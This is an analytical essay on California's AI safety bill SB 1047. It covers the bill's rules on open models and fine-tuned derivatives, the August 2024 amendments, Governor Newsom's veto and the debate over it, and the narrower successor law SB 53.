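The tests were the harder problem for open models. The developer's protocol had to cover derivatives as well as the original model and assess the risks of later modifications. The bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. The developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative could cause a critical harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, block accounts and fix weaknesses. After publishing the weights, it can't do this for copies that other people hold, so it has to decide before release whether the model would be safe enough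 with its safeguards removed.

*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, says that a developer could release any covered model openly after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked certain "highly hazardous capabilities". This condition is not a ban on open models, but it could stop the open release of future models if they were capable enough and nobody found safeguards that survive modification.

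The original developer was responsible for other people's changes to a model as long as their fine-tuning stayed below the bill's limit, even if they had removed the safeguards or combined the model with other software. MultiState quoted Mowshowitz's explanation, written when the limit was 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model, that below that level "you did most of the work, so you still bear the consequences".

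The committee doubted that developers could bear this responsibility. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less text. If computing shrinks in the same proportion, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would begin to change its behaviour after about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about an hour for around $2. The limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP was 20 million times higher. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the original developer would have been responsible for nearly every altered copy that anybody made.

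The committee's remedy was to let the Division revise the limit. Mowshowitz relied on the standard of care. He wrote that by August, if someone fine-tuned a company's model and caused a disaster with it, the company was liable only if the disaster resulted from its own failure to take reasonable care and the wrongdoer could not have caused it by other means. The August rule on fines supports him on the first condition, since it applied to "a violation that causes death or bodily harm" or damage to property, or that created an imminent threat. His second condition is too broad, because the final text excluded information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere but had no general exclusion for harms that were possible by other means.

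The bill's final text was also unclear about who was responsible for cheaply modified models. Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer remained responsible for any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But the bill's definition of a derivative seems to include a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves nobody responsible for most fine-tuned copies. This was presumably a drafting error, and I expect a court would have preferred Mowshowitz's reading.

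### If Meta stopped releasing its models

One of the founders' worries remains plausible after a careful reading of the bill. A start-up with no duties of its own could still suffer if a large developer stopped publishing weights for fear of being liable for what others did with them. Meta, whose Llama models many start-ups use, raised this possibility. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, as telling legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

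Mowshowitz accepted in the *Guide* that this could happen, and called it the one scenario in which the bill would slow AI down substantially. He argued that if Meta could not stop people from using Llama to do terrible things, it would have a problem under the bill only if they could not have done the same things without Llama. If Meta also had no reasonable way to prevent the harm, his advice on releasing the model was "Don't do that!" He added that negligence law already gave Meta reason not to release such a model, and that the bill would hold back open models more than closed ones only to the extent that they were more dangerous.

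Mowshowitz also denied that the effect would drive start-ups out of California, because no model is "open in Texas and closed in California", and he offered to bet on it. This answers the threat of relocation well, but if the bill had led a developer to keep a model closed, start-ups everywhere would have lost access to it.

The sums involved partly support his argument about existing law. The bill's fine for a first violation would be at most $20 million for a model that cost $200 million to train, while a cyberattack had to do at least $500 million of damage, or cause mass casualties, to count as a critical harm. Victims could already sue for that damage. The fine alone would not do much more to deter a company willing to risk those suits, though the Attorney General's involvement and the written safety plan would make the company more likely to lose in court.

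However, the dilemma depends on Meta knowing which kind of model it has. In practice, Meta might still be unsure after testing, and its lawyers would be unsure what a court would consider reasonable. Meta would bear the legal risk of a release, while much of the benefit would go to start-ups that pay nothing for the weights. It might therefore hold back a model that was safe enough to release. Mowshowitz's answer does not address this case, because it covers only models that would be negligent to release.

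Settling the question would require evidence of how large developers handle borderline models. The founders' claim would gain support if a company's tests found no serious danger, even with the safeguards removed, and it still kept the weights private and cited the law. Evidence that the withheld models gave people substantial help towards a critical harm, which they could not get elsewhere, would support Mowshowitz. The effect on start-ups would also depend on how much worse the remaining open models were. Nobody had such evidence in June 2024, when no publicly known model, open or closed, was large enough for the bill to cover.

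## The amendments, the veto and the law that followed

### What changed in August

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August 2024, with a long list of amendments. Many came from Anthropic, a San Francisco company that trains some of the largest AI models and had offered to support the bill if legislators changed it.

In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz compared the amended text with the requests in Anthropic's letter. By his count, legislators fully granted three of the six major requests, mostly granted two and refused one, which was to drop the rule that operators of large computing clusters identify their customers. Of the nine minor requests, they granted five, partly granted three and refused one. Anthropic had wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, but legislators kept the 72-hour limit because it matched an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents.

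Dean Ball was less sure that Anthropic had got what it wanted. He read its letter as asking for a developer's liability to depend largely on the quality of its safety plan. In the final text, the plan was only one of the things a court would consider.

The amendments dealt with much of the founders' letter, though not all of it:

| Complaint in the letter | What changed in August | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
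| Liability and jail | no penalty of perjury; fines only after harm or an imminent threat; only harms that the model "materially" enabled | developers' duties still extended to other people's modifications |
| Metrics that go out of date | a fixed $10 million minimum for fine-tuners | an agency could adjust the FLOP thresholds |
| Shutdown and open source | a fine-tuner answers only for its own computing | the shutdown duty, which since June had not reached copies that other people downloaded; the safety plan still had to cover modified versions |
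| Vague language | reasonable care, with factors for courts to weigh | courts would decide what was reasonable |

The rule that counts only a fine-tuner's own computing matters to start-ups that build on open models. A downloaded model may already have been heavily fine-tuned, and whoever downloads it may have no way to tell how much. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a company would have duties only if it did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself.

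Some of the other changes added to developers' obligations. Developers now had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the Frontier Model Division. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and the Attorney General could seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misreported their findings. The supervising board grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

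Anthropic and others had asked for most of the changes, so the overlap with the founders' complaints does not show that their letter caused them. But the reaction of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that the changes were substantial. He had shared the founders' second and third complaints, and his two main worries were that a fixed computing threshold would cover more and more models and that a shutdown duty might in effect ban open source. He wrote that recent versions had resolved both and that the August text went further, though he did not endorse the bill.

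People who wanted a strong law were unhappy with the amendments. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who still supported the bill, complained that the state could now use it only after something had gone badly wrong. This was a little too pessimistic, because the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Mowshowitz thought the amended bill would do less good than the old one but had a better ratio of benefits to drawbacks and a better chance of passing.

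### The exemption that opponents removed

In June, opponents of the bill had already won the removal of the limited duty exemption for models behind the frontier, which made the bill more burdensome. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #69* that people had mistaken the exemption for a trap, with some believing that nobody could train a model without it. He found it hard to feel much sympathy, because the added burden would fall on the people who had demanded the change.

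He did not think losing the exemption would do much harm, because it could only help with models that cost more than $100 million and were still behind the frontier. The developer of such a model could write a short safety plan saying that it was obviously not dangerous because much stronger models already existed. Without the $100 million condition, he wrote, losing the exemption would have been "quite bad". The exemption's removal is a good example of opponents misreading the bill, but it had almost no effect on the kind of company that signed the founders' letter.

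The August amendments required developers to record their specific tests before deployment instead of before training, which eased a problem much like the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22. Legislators might have saved the exemption with a similar change, letting developers claim it after testing the finished model, but the committee had also objected to exempting large models at all.

### The votes

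The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the record of the California Legislature. When the Senate first passed the bill in May, only one senator had voted against it. Wiener's press releases, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give the counts as 49–15 and 29–9.

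The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold but fell six short of it in the Assembly. Mowshowitz had written in August that California's legislators never override vetoes, and they did not override this one.

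### The governor's reasons

Newsom's main objection was nearly the opposite of the founders'. Newsom (2024) complained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also objected that the bill took no account of how people used a model, such as whether they used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI's capabilities were developing.

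Newsom's veto message does not mention start-ups, open-source AI, prison or the shutdown duty. It is closest to the founders' letter on metrics, where he questioned whether the state should regulate by cost and computing at all. He wrote that the rules had to keep pace with the technology, and warned that the bill might curtail innovation, but did not say whose. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted," although a safety protocol was the central requirement of the bill he was vetoing.

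### Mowshowitz's response

Mowshowitz went through the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and did not believe its main reason. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. Weeks before the veto, Newsom had talked about the bill's "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took as a worry about small companies. He also quoted Michael Cohen's point that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who took at least some of the governor's words as sincere.

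Mowshowitz suggested three other explanations for the veto: that Newsom feared for the industry, that lobbying had worked, or that it served his presidential ambitions. The remark about a chilling effect is some evidence for the first, but Mowshowitz had no direct evidence for the other two.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress among the bill's opponents, and Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers among its supporters. Some of those members of Congress had written to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in August and referred people to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher who opposed it. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

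After the veto, CalChamber president Jennifer Barrera thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although Newsom's stated objection was that the bill did not cover smaller models. None of this shows which argument persuaded him.

Mowshowitz had a better answer to the objection about basic functions. The bill set a standard for whether a model was safe enough to release, and developers did not have to meet a separate standard for each way customers used it. A law that regulates how AI is used has to apply to its users, many of which are small companies. He also thought such a law would fail to prevent catastrophes, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and nobody can enforce limits on a model whose weights are public.

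Newsom signed another bill that month, AB 2013, which applies to many companies, including small ones, that SB 1047 would not have covered. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of its training data, including the sources and whether any of it is under copyright. The duty is fairly light, but the law has no minimum size and no general exception for open models, and it also covers people who substantially modify a system. It took effect in January 2026.

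He also proposed using share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 threatened the industry. The shares of the large technology companies hardly moved on 17 September, when the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent, or on the first trading day after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the AI industry, since any big slowdown would hurt Nvidia, which sells most of the chips.

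This test can detect only a very large effect. Suppose investors thought the bill would cut Nvidia's value by 3 percent. A 26-percentage-point fall in the bill's chances should then have raised the share price by about 0.8 percent, a rise that normal daily price changes could easily hide. The test also provides little evidence about the founders' start-ups, which had no public share price and could suffer from losing access to open models while Nvidia did well. It is decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would cripple AI, but the founders' letter made a more moderate claim.

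### Known facts or forecasts

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence resembles an argument Ball had made in August, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. Ball accepted that AI might become so dangerous that releasing a model without extensive testing would be reckless. If that happened, he wrote, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he did not think it had happened yet, and he believed that "public policy should react to known facts", not to guesses about a technology whose future was radically uncertain. He counted Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as evidence, but not nearly enough to show that AI had become that dangerous.

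Ball set a high standard because he thought the bill threatened established practices in software. Developers have usually been able to release their work without permission, and open-source licences disclaim liability for what others do with it. Ball considered even a light attack on these practices radical. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm done with a computer, and thought everyone would agree that computing would be worse as a result.

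The analogy overstates what SB 1047 did. By August, developers faced the bill's fines only if they had violated their duties under it, and only for a catastrophe or an imminent threat. Ball also wrote that giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was itself a critical harm, and that users could trick nearly any model into giving them. The bill's definition also required the attack to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

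Ball's objections to the details were stronger. Developers had to describe every year how their safety plans might fall short, and he expected opponents of open models to use these statements against them. Developers also had to show the Attorney General their unredacted plans on request, and those plans might include classified results from tests run with the federal government.

Mowshowitz replied in *AI #78* that Ball would have opposed any similar bill in California, because of his political philosophy and because he did not think the risks were imminent. He thanked Ball for arguing mostly about specifics, but objected to his suggestion that the bill was about legislators' egos. In the *Guide*, Mowshowitz gave a fuller answer to the charge that it was too early to regulate. He argued that AI was improving exponentially and that the leading companies expected human-level systems within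 three to five years, so a government that waited for certainty would act too late. If it waited for a disaster, it would probably pass a much worse law in a hurry.

He also replied to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who said the bill had "little evidentiary basis". He wrote that if catastrophes were so unlikely, taking reasonable care to prevent them would require very little. This is right about the safety measures, but less so about the audits and paperwork, which a developer would have to pay for even if its model were harmless.

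Mowshowitz and Ball disagree partly about how to learn the facts that Ball wanted. Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests that developers run themselves, and without a law they can decide what to publish. Mowshowitz's case is therefore strongest for the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would produce that evidence. His case is weaker for the shutdown duty and the new fines, which would need some other justification. A legislator partly convinced by both men could have kept the publishing and reporting duties and dropped the shutdown duty and the fines.

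### SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that Li and two other experts, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help the state develop new guardrails for AI. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which his office presented as enacting the recommendations of the governor's expert group. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

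| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Money test | the model's computing cost more than $100 million | the developer's yearly revenue is above $500 million, for the main duties |
| Published safety plan | yes | yes |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no |
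| Shutdown duty | yes, for copies the developer controls | no |
| Fines | up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | up to $1 million per violation |
| Duty of reasonable care | yes | no |

Anthropic had asked for the 15-day period in 2024. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute, a public computing cluster that start-ups could use.

SB 53's revenue test reduces the obligations of some companies that SB 1047 would have covered. A start-up with $40 million of revenue might raise enough money to spend $150 million training a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. SB 53 requires it to publish a short report when it releases the model and to report serious incidents, but not to publish a full safety framework. The new test can be stricter for a large company. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP for $82 million,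 SB 53 covers the model, but SB 1047 would not have.

SB 53 drops almost everything the founders objected to in their first and third complaints. It does not make officers certify anything under penalty of perjury, require a kill switch or create new liability for other people's misuse. It keeps the fixed computing threshold, so their complaint about metrics still applies. A state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them, which also removes the power that worried Ball. Wiener's office said in a press release that some start-up founders welcomed the law, but because he sponsored it, this is weak evidence of what most founders thought.

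SB 53 also makes the reason Newsom gave for his veto harder to believe. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and then signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for the richest developers. This supports Mowshowitz's doubts. But SB 53 requires much less, and Newsom had consulted his experts since the veto, so he may have thought a narrow law was acceptable if it was mainly about disclosure.

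Mowshowitz's own forecast was poor. He had called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get", and warned after the veto that opponents would probably face a much heavier law aimed at particular uses of AI, though he allowed that Newsom might change his mind. California's next major law on catastrophic risk was lighter than SB 1047 and regulated frontier developers, as he had wanted. Whether it is also a better law depends on how much SB 1047's audits and duty of care would have achieved.

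SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after two federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 would remain in force unless Congress or a court blocked it.

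The founders' prediction that California would lose its AI talent is difficult to test against SB 53, which lacks the provisions they said would drive people away. If companies stayed, that would be little evidence about SB 1047, and any that left might have gone because of taxes, housing or the price of electricity. A fair test would need a state that adopted audits, a shutdown duty and liability while its neighbours did not.

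Wiener has since asked for more than SB 53 requires. He and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to agree on a pace of development and have independent parties verify that they kept to it. According to his office, the legislators wanted the companies to act immediately instead of continuing to race while governments caught up.
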